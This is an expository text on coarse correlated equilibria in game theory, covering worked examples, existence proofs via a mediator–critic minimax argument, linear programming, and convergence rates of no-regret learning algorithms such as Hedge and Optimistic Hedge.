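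Correlation can also have no effect on anyone's payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies at one table, while players 3 and 4 play it at another. A mediator tosses two fair coins, tells players 1 and 3 the result of the first, and tells players 2 and 4 the result of the second. Each player plays the result they are told. Players 1 and 3 always play the same action, so the joint distribution is not a product distribution. But opponents at the same table play independently and choose each action with equal probability, so every deviation gain is zero. Babichenko and colleagues describe a family of such games, in which each pair plays its own two-action zero-sum game with a single equilibrium. A joint distribution is then a CE exactly when its marginal on each pair is that pair's equilibrium, regardless of how the pairs are correlated.

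### Pairwise independence is not enough

In the earlier example of three drivers and two coins, any two drivers acted independently, but the joint distribution was not a product. A CCE can have the same structure. Suppose three people in different rooms each set a switch for the same lamp to 0 or 1. The lamp is on when the sum is even, and each person gets 1 if it is on and 0 otherwise. A mediator picks one of the four combinations with an even sum uniformly at random.

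| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The lamp is always on, so everyone gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. No deviation can improve on that, so the distribution is a CCE. It is also an even mixture of four pure Nash equilibria.

Any two people's settings are again independent, but together they determine the third person's. The distribution is therefore not a product distribution, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

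The correlation between the three settings shows up in the deviation gain but not in any pair of settings. A person who always chooses 0 turns the lamp on only when the other two settings match, which happens half the time. The deviation gain is therefore 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, which is impossible under a product distribution.

The formula for the gain requires player i's action to be independent of the other players' actions taken together. If this is true for every player, the distribution is a product. We can show this by separating one player at a time. Player 1's independence from everyone else gives

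σ(a) = σ_1(a_1) × σ_-1(a_-1).

Player 2's action is independent of the actions of players 3 to n, so σ_-1 splits in the same way, and we repeat this until only single players remain. In the lamp game, the first step fails because person 1's setting is independent of person 2's and of person 3's, but not of the two settings together.

### Where Nash equilibria lie in the polytope

The Nash equilibria of a game are the points where its flat-sided CCE polytope meets the curved set of product distributions. In the crossing game, let w, x, y and z again be the probabilities that both drivers stop, only driver 2 goes, only driver 1 goes, and both go. The drivers act independently exactly when wz = xy. The surface wz = xy meets the polytope at only three points, all corners.

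Nash equilibria are not always corners. In the lamp game, all three people tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for person 1 to always choose 0, or to always choose 1, while the other two toss coins. The first equilibrium is an even mixture of the other two, so it is not a corner. This mixture of Nash equilibria is itself a Nash equilibrium, and it remains a product distribution because only person 1's strategy differs between its components.

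Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, find that a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner of the CE polytope if and only if at most two players randomise. Regular equilibria are, roughly, those that change only slightly when the payoffs do. In almost every game, all Nash equilibria are regular.

The simplest case, in which each of n players has two actions, follows from counting action profiles. A corner of the CE polytope gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 profiles, but if every player randomises, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. With three players, that is eight profiles, one more than the maximum for a corner. The harder part of the proof by Rudov and colleagues deals with players who randomise over different numbers of actions.

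A game that Farina takes from Nau and colleagues gives another reason why such an equilibrium may not be a corner. It has three players with two actions each and whole-number payoffs. In its only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first action with the irrational probability (53 − √601)/46, or about 0.619. The corners of a CCE polytope solve linear equations whose coefficients are payoffs, so in this game their probabilities are rational, and the Nash equilibrium cannot be a corner.

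Half of the rule by Rudov and colleagues carries over to CCEs. A regular Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise is never a corner of the CCE polytope, because it is a mixture of other CEs and every CE is a CCE.

The other half fails in rock-paper-scissors. Its Nash equilibrium is its only CE, so the CE polytope is a single point. But the equilibrium is a mixture of two other CCEs. One is uniform over the six outcomes without ties and has weight 2/3, and the other is uniform over the three ties and has weight 1/3. The second is a CCE because committing to it and playing any fixed action both give an expected payoff of 0.

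This happens in any two-player game where each player has m ≥ 3 actions and randomises over all of them. All m² action profiles then have positive probability, but a corner of the CCE polytope can put positive probability on at most 2m + 1 profiles. For m = 3, that is at most seven of the nine profiles.

### The chain of inclusions

Pure Nash equilibria are a special case of mixed ones. We have also seen that every mixed Nash equilibrium is a CE and that every CE is a CCE. We therefore have

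pure Nash equilibria ⊆ mixed Nash equilibria ⊆ CEs ⊆ CCEs.

Each concept allows something that the one before it excludes.

| Step | Distribution that only the larger set contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pure to mixed Nash | Crossing game: each driver independently goes with probability 1/11 | Both drivers randomise |
| Mixed Nash to CE | Crossing game: traffic light | It is not a product distribution |
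| CE to CCE | Rock-paper-scissors without ties | A player told to play Rock prefers Scissors |

The inclusions are not strict in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, all four sets contain only mutual betrayal. Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, the inclusions from mixed Nash equilibria to CCEs also hold for approximate equilibria, with the same ε throughout.

In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) gives a single game in which all four equilibrium concepts differ. Four players each choose one of six roads, numbered 0 to 5. Each player wants to minimize their cost, which is the number of players on their road, including themselves.

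| Concept | Distribution | Expected cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | Everyone takes a different road | 1 |
| Mixed Nash | Each player picks a road at random, independently | 3/2 |
| CE | Two players share a road and the other two are alone, with all such outcomes equally likely | 3/2 |
| CCE | The same, but the occupied roads are always 0, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 5 | 3/2 |

The third distribution is not a product, because each player uses every road equally often, yet the players never take four different roads. It is still a CE. A player who hears a recommendation shares that road with one other player half the time, so on average 1/2 of the other players' total of 3 is on that road and 5/2 are elsewhere. By symmetry, the 5/2 are spread evenly over the five other roads, 1/2 on each. Staying and switching therefore both have an expected cost of 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the player gains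 nothing by switching.

The fourth distribution is still a CCE. A player who commits to a road in advance shares it with an average of 1/2 other players, so their expected cost is 3/2, the same as if they followed the recommendation. But a player who hears "road 2" knows that the occupied roads are 0, 2 and 4. Road 3 must be empty, so moving there reduces the player's expected cost from 3/2 to 1.

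## Why does every finite game have a CCE?

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so every finite game has a CCE.

This proof is correct, but it relies on a harder theorem than it needs. Stein (2018), in *Error in Nash existence proof*, lists only three essentially different proofs of Nash's theorem: one uses a fixed-point theorem, one follows a path to an equilibrium, and one uses topology. Stein also reports an unrepaired error in a fourth attempted proof that avoids all three tools. The CCE conditions are linear inequalities, and linear methods are enough to show that they have a solution.

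Hart and Schmeidler gave a proof of this kind for CEs in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989). Their result extends to some infinite games that have no Nash equilibrium, where the short proof does not apply. Farina simplifies the argument for CCEs in *Computation of exact equilibria* (2024) and explains how it leads to an algorithm for computing them.

### The mediator and the critic

Take any finite game and imagine a second game between its mediator and a critic. The mediator picks an action profile a. At the same time, the critic picks one player i and one fixed action b_i. The critic then receives what player i would have gained by playing b_i,

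u_i(b_i, a_-i) − u_i(a),

and the mediator loses the same amount, so this auxiliary game is zero-sum. For the crossing game, the critic's payoffs are as follows.

| Mediator picks | Critic picks "1 stops" | "1 goes" | "2 stops" | "2 goes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both stop** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Only driver 1 goes** | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Only driver 2 goes** | 0 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| **Both go** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

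A mixed strategy for the mediator is a joint distribution σ over action profiles. If the critic picks i and b_i against σ, its expected payoff is player i's average gain from committing to b_i. So σ is a CCE exactly when no choice gives the critic more than 0. The traffic light puts probability 1/2 on each of the two middle rows, which gives the critic −1/2 for either "stops" column and −5 for either "goes" column.

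We need to show that the mediator has such a strategy in every finite game.

### Replying to a known mixture

Suppose first that the critic randomises and the mediator knows the probabilities. Let y_i(b_i) be the probability that the critic picks player i and action b_i, and let Y_i be the total probability that the critic picks player i. The mediator replies with a product distribution, in which each player i draws an action independently from a distribution x_i.

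- If Y_i is positive, then x_i(b_i) = y_i(b_i)/Y_i, so player i uses each action in proportion to the critic's weight on it.
- If Y_i is zero, the critic never picks player i, and x_i can be any distribution.

The critic's expected payoff is a sum with one part for each player:

Σ_i Σ_{b_i} y_i(b_i) [u_i(b_i, x_-i) − u_i(x)].

If Y_i is zero, player i's part is zero. Otherwise y_i(b_i) = Y_i x_i(b_i), and player i's part is

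Y_i [Σ_{b_i} x_i(b_i) u_i(b_i, x_-i) − u_i(x)] = Y_i [u_i(x) − u_i(x)] = 0.

The critic's expected payoff is therefore zero. On average, the critic proposes that player i replace one random draw from x_i with another. Both draws are independent of what the other players do, so the replacement doesn't change player i's expected payoff.

For example, suppose the critic picks "1 stops" with probability 0.4, "1 goes" with probability 0.1 and "2 goes" with probability 0.5. The mediator replies by having driver 1 go with probability 0.2 and driver 2 always go. Driver 1's expected payoff is −2. Always stopping would gain driver 1 2 and always going would lose 8, so the gain from these two deviations, weighted by the critic's probabilities, is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 0. Driver 2 already goes, so "2 goes" gains nothing.

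### One distribution for every deviation

The mediator's reply to one mixture may not be a CCE. If the critic picks "1 goes" and "2 goes" with probability 1/2 each, the mediator replies by telling both drivers to go, which causes a crash. The critic gets 0 from those two proposals but could get 10 by proposing that one driver stop. For a CCE, the mediator has to choose σ first, and the critic can then respond to it.

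John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game. If G(σ, y) is the critic's expected payoff, then

min_σ max_y G(σ, y) = max_y min_σ G(σ, y).

On the right side, the mediator replies to y and can always keep the critic's payoff at 0, so the right side is at most 0. The left side is therefore at most 0 too, which means that a single σ keeps the critic's payoff at or below 0 against every mixture. This includes every fixed deviation by every player, so σ is a CCE.

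Proving the minimax theorem does not require a fixed-point theorem. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) proves a version suitable for an advanced undergraduate course. Farina derives the minimax theorem from linear programming duality or from the existence of learning algorithms whose regret vanishes.

The value of the auxiliary game is the smallest that the players' largest deviation gain can be, so a value of −ε means that the original game's strongest CCE has strength ε. In the crossing game the value is −1/2, because the traffic light is the strongest CCE. A two-player zero-sum game has no strong CCE, so the value is 0.

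### What the proof for correlated equilibrium adds

In Hart and Schmeidler's original version, the critic can react to recommendations. The critic picks a player i and two actions, a_i and b_i, and receives the gain from switching to b_i only when the mediator has recommended a_i. Let y_i(a_i → b_i) be the probability of this choice. Playing each action in proportion to the critic's weights no longer works, because the weights now depend on where the switch starts. The mediator instead needs an x_i that satisfies, for every action a_i,

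x_i(a_i) Σ_{b_i} y_i(a_i → b_i) = Σ_{c_i} x_i(c_i) y_i(c_i → a_i).

The left side is how often the critic's proposals move player i away from a_i, and the right side is how often they move player i to a_i. If the two sides are equal for every action, the proposals don't change the distribution of player i's actions, and the critic's expected payoff is again zero. Von Stengel's slides *Existence via LP Duality* describe the critic's mixture as a Markov chain, a process that jumps between actions with fixed probabilities, and x_i as its stationary distribution.

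In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the critic proposes that player 1 switch from Rock to Scissors with probability 1/2, from Scissors to Paper with probability 1/4, and from Paper to Rock with probability 1/4. The balancing distribution puts 1/5 on Rock and 2/5 each on Paper and Scissors. Each switch then happens with probability 1/10, so every action gains as much probability as it loses.

A fixed deviation ignores the recommendation, so for CCEs y_i(c_i → a_i) is the same for every c_i. If we write it as y_i(a_i), the balance condition becomes x_i(a_i) Y_i = y_i(a_i), which is the proportional rule from the CCE proof. The CE proof therefore has the extra step of showing that a stationary distribution exists. Viossat (2008) points out in *Properties and applications of dual reduction* that this existence also follows from the minimax theorem, so the CE proof, like the CCE proof, needs no fixed-point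 theorem for general continuous maps.

### Nau and McCardle's betting argument

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) give another elementary proof, which they found independently of Hart and Schmeidler. They imagine an outside observer who bets with the players. A player who chooses one action over another should be willing to accept a bet that pays the chosen action's payoff minus the alternative's. The observer sets the size of each bet in advance. They call an outcome *jointly coherent* if the observer cannot win money at that outcome with any set of such bets without risking a loss at some other outcome.

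In the prisoner's dilemma, the observer can bet with each suspect that betrayal would have been better than loyalty. A loyal suspect pays the observer one unit for each year that betrayal would have saved. If both stay loyal, each pays 1; if only one does, that suspect pays 2; if both betray, nobody pays. The observer never loses and wins unless both betray, so mutual betrayal is the only outcome that can be jointly coherent.

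The proof has two steps.

1. At least one outcome is jointly coherent. Otherwise, the observer could add together the winning bets for each outcome and make a profit whatever the players did. But if each player used a stationary distribution for those bets, the observer's expected profit would be zero, which is a contradiction.
2. An outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some CE. This follows from a variant of Farkas' lemma, a result about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions.

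Together, the two steps prove that a CE exists, so a CCE does too. The second step also shows which outcomes can occur in a CE. The same lemma gives a test for CCEs if the size of a player's bet against a fixed action must be the same whatever the player chooses. An action profile has positive probability in some CCE exactly when no combination of these bets wins at that profile without losing at any other.

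### A CCE with few action profiles

Let M be the total number of actions, counting every player's actions separately. Because the CCE conditions are linear, every finite game has a CCE that gives positive probability to at most M + 1 action profiles. We can prove this by starting with any CCE and removing profiles.

Suppose a CCE σ gives positive probability to K profiles, where K is greater than M + 1. We want to change these probabilities so that the changes add up to zero and the average gain from each of the M fixed deviations stays the same. These conditions are M + 1 linear equations in K unknowns, all with zero on the right side, so they have a nonzero solution. Some probabilities must fall, because the changes add up to zero. If we keep applying the same change, one of the probabilities eventually reaches zero. The deviation gains are unchanged, so the result is still a CCE, and a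 strong CCE stays just as strong. We can repeat this until at most M + 1 profiles remain.

Every game with n players and m actions each has a CCE that gives positive probability to at most nm + 1 action profiles. With 20 players and two actions each, that is at most 41 of the 1,048,576 profiles. Babichenko and colleagues compare this limit with the one Germano and Lugosi proved for CEs, nm(m − 1) + 1. With ten players and ten actions each, the two limits are 101 and 901. Both grow linearly with the number of players, whereas the number of action profiles grows exponentially.

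The number of profiles sometimes has to grow with the number of actions, as in the hide-and-seek game. Babichenko and colleagues show that it sometimes has to grow with the number of players too. They again use n pairs of players, with each pair in a separate zero-sum game, and choose the payoffs so that both players in pair k use their first action with probability 1/2ᵏ in equilibrium. Every CCE must reproduce these probabilities, so it must contain a set of profiles with total probability 1/2, another with total probability 1/4, and so on down to 1/2ⁿ.

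The smallest total is 1/2ⁿ, so some profile must have probability at most 1/2ⁿ. That profile cannot produce the next total, 2/2ⁿ, by itself, so there must be another with probability at most 2/2ⁿ. Together they have probability at most 3/2ⁿ, which is less than the next total, 4/2ⁿ, so there must be a third. Continuing in this way gives at least n profiles. The general upper limit for this game is 4n + 1.

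A short list always exists, but finding the shortest one can be difficult. Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding a CE with the fewest profiles is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

### Rational probabilities

If all the payoffs are rational numbers, some CCE has only rational probabilities. The CCE polytope has at least one corner, and its corners have rational coordinates for the same reason as those of the CE polytope. A mediator can therefore carry out such a CCE exactly by drawing one card from a finite deck of equally likely cards, each marked with an action profile.

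Nash equilibria can require irrational probabilities, even when the payoffs are rational. With three players, the conditions that make one player indifferent multiply the probabilities of the other two, so the solutions can involve square roots. The three-player game with payoffs from Nau and colleagues has only one Nash equilibrium, which is irrational, but it still has a rational CCE. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (2010) notes that the Nash equilibria of a finite game can form almost any set defined by polynomial equations. In a two-player game they form a finite union of polytopes, and if the payoffs are rational, at least one equilibrium is too.

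In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2014) give an example closely connected to the existence proof. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone's payoff is the sum of the three choices, except that everyone gets 0 if all three choose 1. If each player chooses 1 with probability q, a player's expected payoff is 2q from choosing 0 and 1 + 2q − 3q² from choosing 1. These are equal only when q = 1/√3, or about 0.577, so the only equilibrium in which all three players use the same strategy has irrational probabilities.

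The game also has rational CCEs. In one, a mediator picks one player at random to choose 0 and tells the others to choose 1, which gives everyone 2, the highest payoff in the game. But Stein and colleagues prove that no rational CE of this game is a mixture of distributions in which all three players independently use the same strategy. In the existence proof, the mediator's replies are distributions of this kind when the critic treats the players alike. So an algorithm that treats the players alike and only mixes such replies, using rational numbers, cannot find an exact equilibrium here. This result contradicted a claim about an algorithm that Papadimitriou and Roughgarden published in 2008.

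### Games that are not finite

As we saw, there is no Nash equilibrium when two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) attributes this game to Abraham Wald. If a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0, the game has no CCE either.

In any joint distribution over pairs of numbers, player 2's probabilities add up to 1, so for any η > 0 there is a number N such that player 2 names N or more with probability less than η. Player 1 would therefore win with probability greater than 1 − η by always naming N. Player 2 has a similar deviation. The two players cannot both win, so at least one of them wins with probability at most 1/2 under the distribution. That player could gain more than 1/2 − η by deviating. Since η can be arbitrarily small, the game has no ε-CCE for any ε below 1/2, and therefore no CCE.

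The game would have a CCE if the numbers were capped at some N. The mediator could toss a coin, tell the winner to name N and tell the loser to name 1. A player who commits to following the mediator wins half the time. A player who always names N also wins only half the time, because the opponent names N in the other half. Without the cap, a player could name N + 1 and win every time.

Half of the existence proof still works in the unlimited game. If the mediator knows the critic's mixture, the proportional reply still limits the critic's payoff to zero. But the minimax theorem fails, because a critic who sees the mediator's distribution first can always get a payoff of almost 1/2 or more.

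A CCE exists if there are finitely many players, their action sets are compact and their payoffs are continuous. A closed interval such as [0, 1] is compact, but the set of all whole numbers is not. As Khan and colleagues recount, Glicksberg proved in 1952 that these games have a Nash equilibrium. The usual proof, which Stein outlines, is to replace each action set with a finite grid, find an equilibrium of the resulting finite game, and make the grid finer.

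The limit of CCEs is still a CCE because the players commit before they hear anything, and the gain from switching to a fixed action is the average of a continuous function. That gain therefore converges along with the distributions. It is hard to show the same for CEs, because moving a recommendation slightly can greatly change what a player can infer from it about the other players.

A game with compact action sets may have no CCE if its payoffs are discontinuous. Khan and colleagues cite a zero-sum game by Sion and Wolfe in which two players choose numbers from [0, 1], but jumps in the payoffs rule out even approximate Nash equilibria. The marginals of a CCE in a two-player zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium, so this game has no CCE either.

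A CCE can also exist when there are infinitely many players. Hart and Schmeidler proved that a CE, and therefore a CCE, exists if each player has finitely many actions and the payoffs are bounded and measurable.

Khan and colleagues instead keep the game and change what counts as a mixed strategy. They allow *finitely additive* probabilities, which can give each whole number probability zero while giving the set of all whole numbers probability 1. If an opponent randomises this way, their number exceeds any number a player could fix in advance with probability 1, so no fixed deviation wins. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in such strategies. Hart and Schmeidler had considered finitely additive distributions for CEs, but warned that the resulting equilibria could be "quite unreasonable".

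## How is a CCE found, and how fast does the gap shrink?

Linear programming can find an exact CCE from a game's full payoff table. Players who know only their own payoffs can reach an approximate CCE by playing repeatedly and adjusting their strategies. The gap shrinks over the rounds at a rate that depends on how they adjust.

### The linear program

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The CCE conditions are already linear in the probabilities σ(a), so we only have to choose what to maximise:

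maximise Σ_a c(a) σ(a)

subject to

- Σ_a σ(a) [u_i(b_i, a_-i) − u_i(a)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every action b_i,
- Σ_a σ(a) = 1,
- σ(a) ≥ 0 for every action profile a.

We choose the numbers c(a) according to which CCE we want. If they are all zero, any CCE is a solution. If c(a) is the players' total payoff at a, any solution is a CCE with the highest expected total. In Moulin and Vial's game, where the only CE gives each player 3, the highest total in a CCE is 9. One solution puts probability 1/2 on (Middle, Centre) and 1/2 on (Bottom, Right). Each player then expects 4.5 from committing and at most 3.5 from any fixed action. To find the strongest CCE, we replace the zero in the first condition with a variable ε and minimise ε.

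With n players and m actions each, the program has mⁿ variables, one for each action profile, but only nm deviation inequalities. The program for a CE has the same variables but nm(m − 1) inequalities.

| Game | Variables | CCE inequalities | CE inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing game | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 players, 2 actions each | 1,048,576 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 players, 10 actions each | 10,000,000,000 | 100 | 900 |

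Ha (2026) notes in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that solving the program takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Why Nash equilibria are harder to find

A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy a nonlinear condition, that σ is a product distribution. Finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each can be restated as finding an end of a path in a very large directed graph, where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out. We are given a node where a path starts. That path must end because the graph is finite, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

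A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. An efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class, and nobody has found one. NP-completeness fits poorly here because it concerns whether a solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists.

Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues note that, unless every PPAD problem has an efficient algorithm, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

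### External regret equals the deviation gain

Suppose the players repeat the game for T rounds, and let x^t be their profile of mixed strategies in round t. Player i's external regret is Hannan's regret for the best single action, added up over the rounds instead of averaged:

R_i(T) = max_{b_i} Σ_t u_i(b_i, x_-i^t) − Σ_t u_i(x^t).

The players randomise independently within each round, so round t generates a product distribution σ^t. Let σ̄ be the average of these joint distributions, (σ^1 + … + σ^T)/T. Then

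max_i R_i(T)/T = max_i δ_i(σ̄).

The proof compares the two payoffs in the deviation gain with the two sums in the regret.

1. Expected payoffs are linear in the joint distribution, so player i's commitment payoff under σ̄ is the average of u_i(x^t) over the rounds.
2. The marginal σ̄_-i is the average of the other players' joint distributions over the rounds. The payoff from always playing b_i against it is therefore the average of u_i(b_i, x_-i^t).
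3. Taking the best b_i and subtracting the commitment payoff gives δ_i(σ̄) = R_i(T)/T for every player, and so the two maximums are equal.

The CCE gap of σ̄ is this common value, or zero if the value is negative. A no-regret algorithm is any rule, such as Hannan's, that brings a player's average regret to zero or below in the long run. If every player uses one, the gap of σ̄ goes to zero.

We have to average the joint distributions, not each player's strategy separately. Suppose the two drivers take turns at the crossing, with driver 1 going in odd rounds and driver 2 in even rounds. After an even number of rounds, the average joint distribution is the same as the traffic light's, which has a gap of 0. Each driver's own average strategy is to go half the time, and two drivers who did so independently would have a gap of 2.25. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for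 Constant Regret in Games*, point out that the average can approach a CCE even if the strategies themselves never converge. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also stresses that it is the whole empirical distribution of play that converges. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because their separate averages also approach an equilibrium.

A mediator can sample from σ̄ without computing all its probabilities. It picks one of the T rounds at random, draws each player's action from that player's strategy in that round, and recommends that action to the player.

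### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is the standard no-regret algorithm. We rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and choose a learning rate η > 0. Each player then does the following.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out the payoff v_t(a) that each action a would have earned against the others' strategies.
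4. Multiply the weight of each action by e^(ηv_t(a)), and return to step 2.

To bound the regret, we follow the sum of one player's weights, W. It starts at m. Let x_t(a) be the probability of action a in round t, and let r_t = Σ_a x_t(a) v_t(a) be the player's expected payoff. The round multiplies W by

Σ_a x_t(a) e^(ηv_t(a)) ≤ e^(ηr_t + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1. After T rounds, W is therefore at most m × e^(ηΣ_t r_t + η²T/8). On the other hand, W is at least the weight of any single action b, which is e^(ηΣ_t v_t(b)). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

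Σ_t v_t(b) − Σ_t r_t ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the player's regret for b. A high learning rate makes the first term on the right small, since the player soon shifts to good actions, but it enlarges the second, because the player overreacts to each round. The best choice is η = √(8 ln m/T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln m/2) and CCE gap ≤ √(ln m/(2T)).

With ten actions per player, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 11,513 rounds, and the bound for a gap of 0.001 is about a hundred times as large. The bound doesn't depend on the number of players, though that number affects the work of computing payoffs in each round.

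The proof gives something away in two places, and Balsubramani (2026), in *The concentration game*, replaces both inequalities with an exact account. For a constant learning rate and equal starting weights, it reduces to

regret for b = (1/η) Σ_t ln Σ_a x_t(a) e^(η(v_t(a) − r_t)) + (ln m + ln x_{T+1}(b))/η.

For small η, each round's term in the first sum is about η/2 times the variance of the payoffs under the player's strategy. A round therefore adds little regret when the player's actions all earn nearly the same payoff, or when the player has nearly settled on one action. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each round's term by η/8, whatever the variance.

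The difference can be large, as in the crossing game. After rescaling, stopping always pays 10/11, and going pays the probability that the other driver stops. With η = 1, each round multiplies a driver's odds of going by e^(1/11 − p), where p is the other driver's probability of going. Both drivers start at 1/2, so their probabilities stay equal. They fall to about 0.40 in the second round and 0.33 in the third, and approach 1/11, the probability in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Each driver's regret levels off at about 7.1 in the original payoffs, and most of it comes from the first ten rounds. The gap is therefore about 0.07 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 1,000, shrinking at the rate 1/T. But the CCE that the drivers approach gives each of them an expected payoff of 0 in the original game.

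### Faster rates when everybody is optimistic

Hedge converges more slowly in other games. Chen and Peng (2020) prove in *Hedging in games* that its rate is in general no better than 1/√T, and that this limit already holds for some games with two players and two actions each.

Against an opponent who can choose payoffs at will, no algorithm can beat √T regret. Learning players are not such opponents. A player's payoffs change only when the others change their strategies, and if they do so gradually, the last round is a good forecast of the next. Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast by counting the latest payoffs twice. In step 4, it multiplies the weight of action a by

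e^(η(2v_t(a) − v_{t−1}(a))).

The subtraction removes the previous round's forecast, so only the newest round counts double.

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, show how much this helps. Their starting point is a bound on regret that Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* with explicit constants, for η up to 1/8:

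regret ≤ (ln m)/η + (2η/3) D − (η/3) V.

D is the sum over all rounds of the variance of the change in payoffs since the previous round, and V is the sum of the variance of the previous round's payoffs. Both variances use the player's current strategy. If D is at most V/2 + B, the V terms cancel and the regret is at most (ln m)/η + 2ηB/3. It is therefore enough to show that payoffs change little from round to round compared with how much they differ between actions.

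Daskalakis and colleagues do this by looking at changes in payoffs, changes in those changes, and so on. When every player uses Optimistic Hedge with a small enough learning rate, these higher-order changes shrink exponentially with their order, up to order log T. As a result, B grows only as (log T)⁵, and regret is of order n log m (log T)⁴. The CCE gap is this regret divided by T, so it shrinks as 1/T apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses had reached regret of order T^(1/4) for any number of players and, in Chen and Peng's work, T^(1/6) for two.

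In 2025 the best rate was (log T)/T, which *Cautious Optimism* (2025) achieves. Its algorithm slows a player's learning when the player's regret is very negative, meaning that the player is doing much better than any fixed action would. Proofs in this area often bound the sum of all players' regrets, where one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret.

The remaining logarithm was removed in August 2026. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, gave an algorithm that keeps every player's regret below a fixed limit in every finite game, however many rounds are played. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, independently found a similar algorithm with a much smaller limit. Both algorithms forecast payoffs from more than the last round, and the forecast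 becomes more elaborate as the number of players grows. Soleymani and Piliouras then obtained an even smaller limit with a forecast that uses only the last round.

In the table, n is the number of players and m the largest number of actions. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| Source | Algorithm | CCE gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation above | Hedge | √(log m/T) |
| Chen and Peng | Optimistic Hedge, two players | (log m/T)^(5/6) |
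| Daskalakis and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge | n log m (log T)⁴/T |
| *Cautious Optimism* | Optimistic Hedge with adaptive pacing | n (log m)² log T/T |
| Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar | Long-history forecasts | n²¹ (log m)⁴/T |
| Abbadi and colleagues | Long-history forecasts | n³ (log m)²/T |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | Regret matching with a one-round forecast | √n log m/T |

An algorithm with a better rate can still need more rounds if its constants are larger. Soleymani and Piliouras prove that regret never exceeds 96√n(2 + log m). With ten players and ten actions each, the bound is about 1,306, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 131,000 rounds, compared with 11,513 for Hedge. Their guarantee requires fewer rounds than Hedge's only for gaps below about 0.0009. For a gap of 0.0001, it requires about 13 million rounds, compared with 115 million for Hedge.

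Ha's *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) improved the regret bound for plain Optimistic Hedge to order √n log m log T. In a second paper, Ha proved that the algorithm's regret stays bounded forever if its fixed learning rate is small enough. The proof shows that such a bound exists for each number of players and actions but gives no way to calculate it.

Dagan and colleagues found that the size of the regret depends on whether there are more than two players. With two players, a learning rate proportional to 1/m keeps regret below order m log m. Player 2's payoffs change only when player 1 changes strategy, and player 1 does so only when player 1's own payoffs differ between actions, so those differences limit the changes in player 2's payoffs. This limit can fail with three or more players. For that case, Dagan and colleagues construct games in which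 some player's regret is exponential in nm and grows in proportion to T unless the learning rate is exponentially small.

In these games, two players respond to each other in a repeating four-round cycle while a third reacts to them. A small oscillation in a player's payoffs changes how fast that player's regret grows, in proportion to ½ − cos ω, where ω is 2π divided by the length of the cycle. Regret therefore grows more slowly if the cycle is longer than six rounds, because the last round's payoffs predict the next round's well, and faster if the cycle is shorter, because the payoffs have already changed by the time the player responds.

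Adjusting the learning rate during play avoids the problem. In *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026), each player lowers their learning rate as their regret moves away from zero in either direction, with regret measured against a smoothed version of the best fixed action. This restores a limit of order √n log m, the same as Soleymani and Piliouras's.

All these fast rates require every player to use the algorithm and to learn what each of their actions would have earned. Abbadi and colleagues explain that players who see only the payoff of the action they took cannot in general have bounded regret.

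### Near a Nash equilibrium or at a strong CCE

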